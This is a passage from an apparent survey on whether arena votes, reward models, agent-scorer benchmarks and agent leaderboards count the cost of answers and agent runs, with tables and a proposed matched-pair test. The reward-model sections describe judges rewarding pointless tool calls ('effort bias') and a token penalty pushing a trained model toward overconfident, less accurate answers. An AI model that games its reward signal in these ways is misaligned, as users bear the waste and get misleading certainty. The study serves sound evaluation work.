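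The two comparisons support each other. The random draw makes it unlikely that different kinds of visitors explain the result, and the identical texts rule out different wording. The prompts were narrow, since the draw covered only repeated questions, such as the capital of France, and ten prompts supplied 62% of the eligible answers. It's also unclear whether people thought less work had gone into an instant answer or found a block of text harder to follow. Either way, voters were less likely to favor the replayed answer, even though it cost the platform almost nothing and reached the visitor sooner.

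Slowness had much less effect on the vote. Chen and colleagues studied it using congestion. On days when a provider was busy, its models took longer to write answers of the same length, for reasons unrelated to the visitor. These delays had no detectable effect on how often an answer won or lost. For a doubling of the wait, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so a modest penalty remains possible.

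Longer waits did make people less likely to continue. Across 324,029 conversations, 23% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection, slower replies also made users less likely to send another message. That evidence is more mixed, because the estimate based on congestion was indistinguishable from zero for the GPT-4 generation of models.

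Why would people who dislike waiting not vote against it? A vote compares two answers, and a delay that affects both cancels out. If waiting takes an amount w off the value of each answer, and the answers are otherwise worth a and b to the visitor, the difference is

(a − w) − (b − w) = a − b

The vote depends only on that difference, so it is the same whether w is two seconds or two minutes. Even when only one answer is slow, a visitor who wants to compare them has to wait for both, and can't recover the time by voting for the quicker one. The same would be true of money in an arena that charged for answers, since the visitor would have paid for both before voting.

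Chen and colleagues suggest publishing follow-up rates next to preference scores. These rates do reflect the burden of waiting, but they need careful interpretation because some people stop once they have what they came for. An assistant that gives an incomplete answer will also get more follow-up questions, each of which takes more of the user's time and effort.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

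Arena operators know that presentation sways voters, and some correct for it. In 2024 LMArena added answer length and formatting to the statistical model behind its rankings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended the method to 137,293 decisive French votes from compar:IA. Their model is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f Δ_f)

Here β_A and β_B are the ratings of the two models, Δ_f is the difference between their answers in a feature f, such as length or amount of bold text, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The ratings then reflect the wins that presentation doesn't account for.

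With all the features in the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal answers, that raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. The corresponding figures were 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These separate figures are rough because long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists. Chen and colleagues, who did not adjust for formatting, found a much stronger link with length. In their data, an answer about 2.7 times as long won 13.9 percentage points more often.

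Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues did not find that the adjusted rankings agree better with outside tests of ability, and they recommend publishing both versions. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case the adjustment removes real quality along with the bias.

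An adjustment like this doesn't fully account for cost. It removes the advantage a long answer gets from its length, so length no longer counts either way, but a user who pays by the token would want length to count against the answer. The size of that penalty can't come from the votes, because the voters weren't paying.

### Showing people a cost before they choose

Researchers have tried showing people what a model uses, but this is usually energy and seldom money. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The question was hypothetical, and nobody bought anything. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour.

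*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) uses an auction to get people to bid what a text is worth to them. Participants review texts from four models and bid up to $15 for the one they choose, and then a random draw sets the price. Someone who bids $3 buys the text for $2 if the draw is $2, but doesn't buy it if the draw is $4. Bidding more or less than their true value can only hurt them. The bids measure an answer's value in dollars, which ordinary preference votes can't do, but they don't show how people choose between answers with known prices. Experiments that show people a real price next to each answer before they vote are hard to find.

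*The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design, which uses energy. People first vote between answers from a large and a small model in the same family. Those who pick the large model then learn that the other answer used less energy, and say whether they would change their choice "assuming a loss in quality". Over 694 questions, about 46% of these voters switched, and the small models' share of wins rose above 75%.

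Both numbers probably overstate the effect. The arena asks only people who chose the large model, so those who were nearly indifferent and change their vote when asked again can only move away from it. The question also makes the responsible answer fairly obvious, and most participants were students doing an assignment. The final share counts every tie as a win for the small model. If each model had won 40% of votes with 20% tied, switching alone would raise the small model's share to about 58%, and adding the ties would raise it to 78%. There is a case for counting ties this way, but people cast those votes before the arena mentioned energy, so the ties don't show its effect.

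Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, showed the cost before people had read any answers. They asked 365 people to choose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. The share who chose the three-star model was 4.7% without energy labels and 39.3% when labels rated it B and the five-star model F.

People who chose the efficient model then rated its answers lower and were less satisfied, although both options ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. The participants chose their own group, so the two groups may already have differed, and the three stars could have lowered expectations even without the energy label. Printing prices beside answers could still have a similar effect, because raters may read a low price as a sign of low quality.

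Patkar and colleagues tested a chatbot that showed estimated energy use before and after each prompt and let people switch between three modes. Only 39% of survey respondents had said they would accept worse performance to save energy, but the 11 people who used the chatbot for five days sent 56% of their prompts in its most efficient mode. The researchers recruited these users through their own contacts and had no comparison group, so the result shows at most that people will use such a control. The estimate shown before sending was also crude, because the chatbot calculated it as if the reply would be as long as the prompt.

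### Should raters judge quality alone?

A developer could reply that raters should judge only quality, and that someone who knows the prices should subtract the cost later.

There are good reasons to keep cost out of raters' votes. Provider logs already contain the cost, so asking raters to estimate it would only add noise. Prices change, and if a vote mixes quality with last year's price, the two can't be separated afterwards. Users also differ in what they'd pay for a better answer. And if the result from Klesel and Messer holds up, showing raters the price first would distort their judgement of quality. Arriaga and colleagues avoid this by recording the preference first and mentioning energy only in a second step.

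Cost can be calculated later only if someone keeps the necessary information. Anthropic's pairs of texts don't include it. compar:IA's electricity estimates and the agent records kept by Chi and colleagues would allow at least a rough calculation. For agent work, a usable record would include the model's name, the tokens it read and wrote (including hidden reasoning), the tool charges and the time taken, for both failed and successful runs. It would also include comparisons that ended in a tie.

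Subtracting cost later raises two further problems. A preference share isn't measured in money, so the 0.41 from the earlier example can't be compared with $1.40 without a cost weight, which the votes don't provide. Long answers may also be penalized twice, because raters who dislike reading them have already marked them down for the time they took, and a charge per token would lower their score again. A developer can limit this by telling raters how to treat length, as Wang and colleagues did, and by counting reading time separately from the bill.

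## Checking whether a reward model penalises cost

A reward model can penalise cost only if its input reflects that cost, so the check starts with the input. Suppose an agent fixes the same bug in two runs, one costing 40 cents and the other $12 because the agent kept re-reading the same files. Both runs end with the same patch and the same closing message. A reward model that receives only the prompt x and the final answer y computes r(x, y), so it gives both runs the same score. More training data can't change that, and reinforcement learning with this reward model gives the agent no incentive to prefer the 40-cent run.

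A scorer that receives the whole trajectory can distinguish the two runs, but it may not penalise the more expensive one for its waste. That depends on the judgements it was trained on or, if it is a language model prompted to act as a judge, on its instructions. Logs also often omit the hidden reasoning, the price per token and the share of the input that came from a cache, so even if a log shows 60 tool calls, there may be no way to tell from it whether they cost $1 or $20.

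### Length bias runs in both directions

Answer length is the only sign of cost available to nearly every scorer. In 2023, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that most of the gain in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the benefit of the usual training. The natural conclusion at the time was that reward models give long answers higher scores and would make assistants wordier and more expensive.

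That conclusion no longer holds for newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older DeBERTa-based one, released in 2023 by the volunteer project OpenAssistant. For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, they had a language model write a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. The reward model had to score the correct answer, concise or padded, above the wrong one. A model that scored only correctness would do equally well with both versions.

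| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | When it is padded | When it is padded, after a correction for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, so its 83.7% came from favouring longer answers. The four newer models tend to favour shorter ones. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers of these models curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and apparently overcorrected.

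The newer models do penalise length, which is a sign of cost, but very crudely. Padding the correct answer added about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, which would cost about 1.6 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. With that padding, the AllenAI model scored the wrong answer higher 25 more times in every hundred. Hardly any user would accept that many more wrong answers to save 1.6 cents each time. A user who pays by the token would want the concise correct answer to score highest, then the padded correct one, then the wrong one. The experiment didn't compare the two correct answers with each other.

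The direction of the bias can change within one reward model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mixes chat, reasoning and safety questions, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give longer answers higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.27), but the same model gave padded maths answers lower scores. The longer answers in a mixed collection may simply be better. An auditor should therefore measure length bias on the kind of work the assistant will do, and compare answers that are equally correct.

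### What happens when a developer removes the bias

The correction in the last column of the table needs no retraining. A reward model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the padded answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

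h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and made no significant difference in Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on concise answers barely changed in any of the four. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to chance, which was its real level on these problems even before the correction.

Like the length adjustment for arena votes, this kind of correction could at best make the score neutral to length. It would still not penalise a response for using more tokens.

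The obvious next step is to subtract a charge for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did so while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The reward became

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value.

As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the share of open-ended trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right, as the chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy,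 so the penalty caused the change.

This is probably because hedging takes words. An assistant can shorten its answer by dropping "I'm not entirely sure, but", and reward models already score answers with that phrase lower. In the experiments by Fein and colleagues, the five models chose a correct answer over a wrong one about 23 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. The length penalty and the reward model therefore both favoured answers that sounded certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, since suppressing one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another.

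The penalty was also very steep. With λ at 8, an answer gains 2.7 points by dropping 34 tokens. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer an answer with a 2.7-point lead 94% of the time. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 34 tokens cost about a seventh of a cent. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the size of the penalty, and the experiment is weak evidence against penalising tokens at a realistic rate.

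Noticing such damage is harder. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can always show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that the fixed set may not contain, and the same corrected reward model can improve one assistant and make another worse.

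They also show that a correction can pass a check and still fail. One published method cut the average correlation between length and reward across a whole collection of answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the four newer reward models ended up favouring short ones, three of them by a wider margin than their original bias.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to choose among newly generated answers, or by training briefly with it, on at least two different starting models. The tester should then track confidence and flattery as well as length and accuracy.

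### What benchmarks for agent scorers reward

An agent can waste far more on unnecessary steps than on a long final answer. Several benchmarks test how well a scorer judges an agent's work by comparing its judgments with agreed labels for whole runs or single steps. If the labels don't account for waste, a scorer gets no credit for detecting it.

The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, collected 272 labels of success or failure for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 346 labels for single steps. Annotators failed a run if it left harmful side effects, but not for redundant, harmless operations such as extra clicks. The team defined a step as correct if it raised the probability of success, incorrect if it lowered that probability, and redundant if it did neither. They left out most redundant steps because these did less harm and were much harder to identify reliably.

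It is hard to judge whether a step was redundant, since a search that found nothing may still have been sensible when the agent made it. But this definition treats redundant steps as neutral, even though a user who pays for every step loses money on them. In one of the judge prompts it tried, the team asked for a list of redundant steps, but nobody can check that list because the steps aren't labelled as redundant or not.

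*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers on 984 decisions, each with a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Some of the wrong calls come from complete runs in which the researchers located the first mistake. They kept only the runs that failed, so runs that reached the goal by a wasteful route contributed no examples. The paper's cost analysis measures the cost of running the scorer, not the cost of the agent's work.

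*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) counts repetition and some kinds of spending. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. If an agent buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, the reviewers record a side effect, whether or not the agent completed the task.

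Language models acting as judges were good at spotting loops but wrongly flagged many runs for side effects. When GPT-4o could read the structure of the final web page, it caught 97% of the repetitive runs, and 80% of the runs it flagged as repetitive were. It also caught 92% of the runs with side effects, but only 8% of the runs it flagged for side effects had any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs for side effects, and 14% of those flags were correct.

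Lù and colleagues suggest that developers could use both signals to penalise agents in training. With these judges, a penalty for side effects would mostly have punished agents that had done nothing wrong. Both judges are several generations old, and current models may do much better.

The judges also rated how close each run came to using only necessary actions, from "Complete Failure" to "Completely Optimal". This question comes closest to measuring cost, but the experts' 3,906 labels cover only success, side effects and repetition, so they can't be used to check these ratings.

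Plan-RewardBench counts waste most clearly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,171 pairs of runs for *Aligning Agents via Planning*. The benchmark's instructions for scoring planning tasks define a redundant call as one that repeats an earlier successful call with the same parameters, unless the user asked for an update. A run with no redundant calls can get the top score of 5. One or two such calls lower it to 4, and significant redundancy lowers it to 3. The judge has to report the number of redundant calls but not the tokens or dollars they used, so repeating a free lookup counts the same as repeating a $5 database query.

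Wang, Hu and colleagues also paired runs of similar length, so that scorers couldn't do well just by favouring longer or shorter runs. In the harder single-turn planning tasks, for example, the preferred runs averaged 4,340 tokens and the rejected ones 4,355. Matching lengths is good practice for testing judgement, but it removes most of the variation in cost. A scorer could do well on Plan-RewardBench and still give a run of 5,000 tokens the same score as an equally good one of 50,000.

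In tasks where the available tools were no help, judges often marked down agents that answered directly and preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this "effort bias". They didn't measure how often it happened, but most of the language-model judges chose the right run between 50% and 70% of the time in these tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Other mistakes also contributed to these low scores. Effort bias is the most worrying result for users because an agent trained with such a judge could learn to make pointless calls at their expense.

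A developer can instruct a judge to prefer runs that take fewer steps. The prompt for comparing runs in *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tells the judge to favour significant progress in fewer steps. It also tells the judge to penalise real loops heavily, but to penalise repetitions only lightly if they vary the approach and bring some improvement. This protects an agent that rewords a failed search. The number of steps is a better stand-in for cost than the length of the answer, since cost closely followed the number of turns in the coding runs that Kumar analysed. It is still only a stand-in, and the prompt gives the judge no token counts or prices.

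Using a judge that favours efficiency can itself raise an agent's costs. When the OPPO team had GPT-4o choose among four candidate actions at each step, the average task used 325,000 tokens, compared with 243,000 when the agent used the first action it generated. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.9%. The comparison doesn't show whether the judge followed the instruction about steps, because generating the extra candidates uses tokens whichever one it picks.

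### A matched-pair test

None of these four benchmarks directly tests whether a scorer prefers the less costly of two runs that achieved the same result. The test proposed here would do that. It adapts the maths experiment by Fein and colleagues, replacing the length of the answer with the cost of the run.

The tester first runs an agent several times on each task and keeps two successful runs with very different costs. Bai and colleagues found that costs vary widely between attempts at the same task, so this should produce plenty of pairs. The tester can also copy a cheap run and insert repeated calls, which guarantees that both runs have the same result. Some of the more expensive runs should cost more for reasons other than length, such as a paid tool or a model with higher prices, because otherwise the test would only measure length bias again.

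Both runs must have achieved the same result, and automatic checks can't always establish this. In AgentRewardBench, rule-based checks recognised only 56% of the runs that experts judged successful, and 16% of the runs the checks passed had failed, so a person should confirm the results. The cost should come from the provider's log, because LLM judges in the same study tended to accept what agents wrote about their own work.

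The scorer then rates every run under three conditions:

- Cost hidden: the scorer gets only the task and the final result.
- Cost visible in the log: it gets the whole trajectory, without prices.
- Cost in dollars: it gets the trajectory and a line stating what the run cost the user.

For each pair and condition, the tester calculates

d = score of the cheaper run − score of the dearer run

and averages d over all the pairs. With the cost hidden, d should be close to zero, and exactly zero if the final results are identical and the scorer gives the same input the same score every time. If it isn't, the scorer likes something else about one of the results, and the tester should subtract that gap from the other two.

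When a judge picks a winner without giving scores, the tester counts how often it picks the cheaper run. The tester also shows each pair in both orders, as Wang, Hu and colleagues do, because some judges favour whichever run comes first. With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference would pick the cheaper run between 43% and 57% of the time in 19 tests out of 20, so a result inside that range is weak evidence of a preference.

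To make the results easier to interpret, the tester can score the same run twice, once with a price of $0.40 and once with $4.00, so that only the price can explain a change in the score. It also helps to start with fairly short runs. On Plan-RewardBench, several scorers did worse than chance once the input passed 32,000 tokens, so an odd preference between two very long runs may only reflect the scorer's poor performance on long inputs.

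The test also needs pairs in which the more expensive run is clearly better and worth its price. For instance, the cheaper agent might have skipped half the task to save 30 cents. Without such pairs, a scorer that always picks the cheaper run would get a perfect score.

| Same result, cost visible in the log | Same result, cost in dollars | Dearer run is better | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|
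| No preference | No preference | Picks the dearer run | The scorer judges quality and ignores cost |
| Prefers the dearer run | Prefers the dearer run | Picks the dearer run | Effort bias, so training would encourage waste |
| No preference | Prefers the cheaper run | Picks the dearer run | The scorer can count cost, but only if someone supplies the figure |
| Prefers the cheaper run | Prefers it no more strongly, whatever the price | Picks the dearer run | The scorer dislikes visible waste but ignores money |
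| Prefers the cheaper run | Prefers it more strongly as the price gap grows | Picks the dearer run | The scorer counts cost and still rewards quality |
| Prefers the cheaper run | Prefers the cheaper run | Picks the cheaper run | Blanket thrift, so training would encourage the agent to do less than the user would have paid for |

A reward model that scores cheap and expensive runs the same until it is given their dollar cost is the easiest to fix, because the developer only has to add that figure to its input. One that penalises visible waste but not dollar cost is more misleading. It would appear to penalise cost on runs full of repeated calls, but would miss an agent that spends the same amount on hidden reasoning.

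Including the prices might also lower the cheaper run's score, because a reward model trained on human judgements could have learned to associate low prices with poor work.

If the scorer does penalise dollar cost, the test also gives a rough estimate of the size of the penalty. Suppose a $2 price difference changes the gap between two scores by 0.3 points. The penalty is then 0.15 points per dollar, which the developer can compare with what users would pay for a better result.

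This test uses fixed pairs, so the proof by Lamparth and colleagues applies to it too, and a scorer could pass and still teach an agent something unwanted. The tester should also let an agent attempt new tasks, perhaps 16 times each, and have the scorer choose the best attempt at each task. The tester should then compare the chosen runs with the average run on cost, success and how often the agent checked its own work. If the chosen runs cost less because the agent stopped testing its code, the scorer still has a fault, though a different one.

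## Checking whether an agent benchmark counts cost

To check whether a benchmark counts cost, take the record of a successful run, add $10 of needless spending to it, and work out the result again. What happens depends on which of four kinds the benchmark belongs to:

- **Cost ignored:** no published figure changes.
- **Cost reported beside the score:** the score stays the same and a separate cost figure rises by $10.
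- **Cost inside the score:** the score falls, at least once spending passes some threshold.
- **Spending as the task itself:** the benchmark tests what the agent chooses to pay for, so the needless purchase is a mistake and can fail the run.

Whether an agent benchmark counts cost depends on the leaderboard, not the tasks. The headline score of SWE-bench Verified leaves out cost, but other groups run the same problems and publish the costs.

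### Why accuracy alone misleads

The demand for cost-controlled evaluation goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Ranking agents by accuracy alone favours whoever spends the most. A language model gives different answers on different tries, so an agent that keeps trying until its program passes some tests will score higher than one that tries once. The paper cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

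"AI Agents That Matter" compared three elaborate published agents with some very simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One simple method called GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than the simple method, and the third cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced these agents had presented cost as a main result.

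Kapoor and colleagues also say that researchers testing whether a new training method works have good reason to avoid measuring cost in dollars, because prices change and large developers can charge less, while a company choosing an agent to buy needs to know the dollar cost. They advise publishing the numbers of input and output tokens as well, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

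An accurate cost can still mislead if people use the system differently from the benchmark. In NovelQA, a model gets all the questions about a novel at once, while a reader would ask them one at a time and pay for the whole novel again with each question. A system that looks up relevant passages cost half as much as one that read the whole book when the questions were asked together, and less than a twentieth as much when they were asked separately. Caching has since made re-reading cheaper, but a benchmark's costs are still a guide to a user's bill only if the benchmark resembles how that user works.

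### Where current benchmarks fall

Some benchmarks have no place for cost at all. *TokenPilot* (2026) gives the scoring formula of Claw-Eval, which tests agents inside isolated computers:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has agents attempt 89 command-line tasks five times each, but as of March 2026 its leaderboard lacked detailed costs for each agent's run, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) has agents place trades and set wages, but its main score is how often they break a rule, such as a minimum wage. Overpaying doesn't affect that score unless it breaks a rule.

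Other leaderboards print a cost beside the score. The best known is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for scientific research, and the OpenHands Index (OpenHands, 2026) does so for software work. This was unusual until recently. When Bragg and colleagues compared AstaBench with ten other suites in August 2025, only three of the ten took any account of cost. The reported cost may also be incomplete. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), whose tasks include training models, reports what each agent spent on calls to its own model but leaves out the cost of processors, which is probably a large part of the real bill.

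*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for high spending from the score, and *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts a solution only if it stays within a budget.

Three benchmarks make spending the task. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to find the cheapest way to plan a trip. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents cheap and expensive ways to find an answer. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gives agents a wallet.

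| Benchmark | State as of | Treatment of cost | Effect of $10 of needless spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | June 2026 | Ignored | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | March 2026 | Ignored in the score, no detailed cost per run | None on the score |
| EconSafeBench (Ling and colleagues) | 2026 | Ignored | None, unless the spending breaks a rule |
| HAL | November 2026 | Beside the score | Cost figure rises |
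| AstaBench | 2025 | Beside the score | Cost figure rises |
| OpenHands Index | June 2026 | Beside the score | Cost figure rises |
| *Singularity-Bench* | November 2026 | Beside the score | Cost figure rises, unless the money went on processors |
| *Competing at Every Price Point* | August 2026 | Inside the score | Score falls, unless the money went on tools |
| *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* | February 2026 | Inside the score | Run fails if it exceeds the budget |
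| CostBench | November 2025 | The task itself | Run no longer counts as the cheapest path |
| EcoAgent-Bench | August 2026 | The task itself | Run fails if it exceeds the budget |
| Agent Money Benchmark | November 2026 | The task itself | Payment task can fail, but on a research question the measured waste can go down |

### What a cost–accuracy frontier shows

For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Their software logs every call to a model, so they calculate costs from measured token counts.

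A plot for each benchmark shows accuracy against cost in dollars and marks the cost–accuracy frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. Straight lines join neighbouring systems on the frontier, because a user could send 30% of the tasks to one and 70% to the other and get a cost and accuracy in between. A system below the line is off the frontier.

A model is on a benchmark's frontier if no other model tested did better for the same money, which doesn't mean it is good for every job. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on it for seven.

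Systems that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. This compares different systems, so it doesn't show whether more tokens would help the system a user already has. To test that, the team ran four models at a lower and a higher effort setting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy, so the user would have paid for more reasoning without getting better accuracy. The results come from 2025 models and mostly from single runs, and newer models may make better use of the higher setting.

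The software around the model can affect cost as much as the model does. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one program cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

HAL's cost figures cover model calls, not what an agent does with the user's money. The team had to search the logs separately to find that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that appears in neither the accuracy nor the cost figures.

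### How far to trust a published cost

Leaderboards can lag behind price changes. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens, but *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) found that HAL still listed 16 runs at the old price. Those runs looked five times as expensive as the same tokens would have been after the cut.

AstaBench, by Bragg and colleagues, records how many tokens each agent used and converts them into dollars with a fixed snapshot of public prices. If the team updates the snapshot, it recalculates every result. The calculation includes discounts for cached text but leaves out discounts for slower service. Using the same prices allows a fair comparison of agents tested months apart, but a buyer pays today's prices and still needs the token counts to work out the current cost.

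A model's token price is a poor guide to what a task will cost. On AstaBench, a simple agent cost twice as much to run on two cheap models as on stronger ones whose tokens cost 3 to 25 times more, because the cheap models took more steps or got stuck in loops. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how agents learn in unfamiliar environments. Kimi K3 did better on it than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost less overall, even though Kimi K3's tokens cost more, partly because it used 560,000 tokens per episode compared with Sonnet 5's 730,000.

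A model's cost also varies with the kind of work. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports figures collected from the OpenHands Index in June 2026. Of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive on SWE-bench Verified, at $935 for 500 problems, and the cheapest at building software from scratch, at $64 for 54 tasks. On 165 information-gathering questions, Claude 5 cost $1,305 and GPT-5.5 cost $122.

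Even counting tokens involves a choice. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up programs, lists three conventions in use:

cost = w_in × new input + w_cache × cached input + w_out × output

The weights on new, re-read and written tokens are (1, 0.1, 1) for "billed" cost, (1, 0, 1) for "effective" cost and (1, 1, 1) for "total" cost. If the agent in the made-up 40-turn run from earlier, with 120,000 new tokens and 2,340,000 re-read ones, also wrote 20,000, its billed cost would be 374,000, its effective cost 140,000 and its total cost 2,480,000. Two papers could therefore report costs for the same run that differ almost eighteenfold. Billed cost is closest to an invoice, but it gives output the same weight as new input, although providers commonly charge five times as much for output.

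Reported costs can also be wrong by mistake. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of 333 HAL runs from the token logs. For the typical run, their figure matched the listed cost, but HAL listed one run at $489.29 instead of $41.76, apparently because the log included cached tokens twice.

Methods for making benchmarks cheaper can also distort the costs they report. Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which roughly halves the work and mostly preserves the ranking of agents. Srinivasan and Menzies found that choosing SWE-bench tasks this way understates the full cost by about 20%, because the hardest problems cost $4.38 per attempt and those of medium difficulty cost $2.59. Shi and colleagues stop a run as soon as a small program can predict whether it will succeed. In one of their examples, the agent made the right edit at step 23 and went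 on testing until step 45. A user would have paid for all 45 steps, so measuring cost requires letting some runs finish.

### Steps on the frontier that may be noise

Even if the costs are right, whether a buyer should pay more for the next system up the cost-accuracy frontier depends on whether it is really more accurate.

Srinivasan and Menzies rebuilt the cost-accuracy frontiers of seven HAL benchmarks and compared each system on a frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, they could not rule out that the two systems were equally accurate.

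On SWE-bench, the most accurate run cost $170.78 for 48 problems, and a cheaper one cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer. Taken at face value, each extra solved problem cost

($170.78 − $34.16) / 7 = $19.52

Plenty of companies would gladly pay that for a fixed bug. But the statistical test looks only at problems that one system solved and the other didn't. If the systems are equally good, each such problem is like a coin toss, and the probability that all m of them favour the same system is

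p = 2 × (1/2)^m

If two systems disagree on five problems and the same system solves all five, p is 6.3%. With six problems, p is 3.1%, so a difference must be at least six problems to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. On 48 problems, that is a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Disagreements rarely all go the same way, and the required gap is larger when they don't. If the expensive system had solved ten problems that the cheap one missed, and the cheap one had solved three that the expensive one missed, the gap would be seven problems but p would be about 9%. Srinivasan and Menzies also correct for making many comparisons, which increases the required gap further.

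Small benchmarks are unlikely to pass. With 33 usable tasks, AssistantBench needs a gap of at least 18.2 points, but its best and worst runs are only 15.2 points apart. On USACO, which has 307 programming problems, all four steps passed.

An unresolved step doesn't mean that the agents are tied. On SWE-bench, fewer than 5% of pairs of runs could be shown to be within ten points of each other. A buyer would do better to test the candidates further, preferably on their own work. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a cheap way to do this: try every candidate on a few tasks, drop the worse half and repeat. It usually found an affordable agent that the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one, and it cost $354, compared with $5,400 for running everything. This assumes the tester knows in advance what each task will cost, which is seldom true.

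### Why a published cost penalises nobody by itself

HAL's page for *SWE-bench Verified* has one column for accuracy and another for total cost. If a developer trains a model on similar problems and rewards it only for passing the tests, cost still does not affect the reward.

A benchmark's cost figure can affect a model only if someone acts on it. The benchmark's operator could rank systems by cost, which would give developers a reason to reduce it. Buyers could choose cheaper systems, and developers who lose customers might then lower their own systems' costs. A developer could also include cost in the training objective.

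*AI Agents That Matter* gives a small example of the last route, using prompts instead of training. An optimiser chose which worked examples to include in an agent's prompt, based only on accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues changed it to favour short prompts as well. Cost fell by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The saving came from having the optimiser use the number of tokens in a prompt, which anyone could already have counted.

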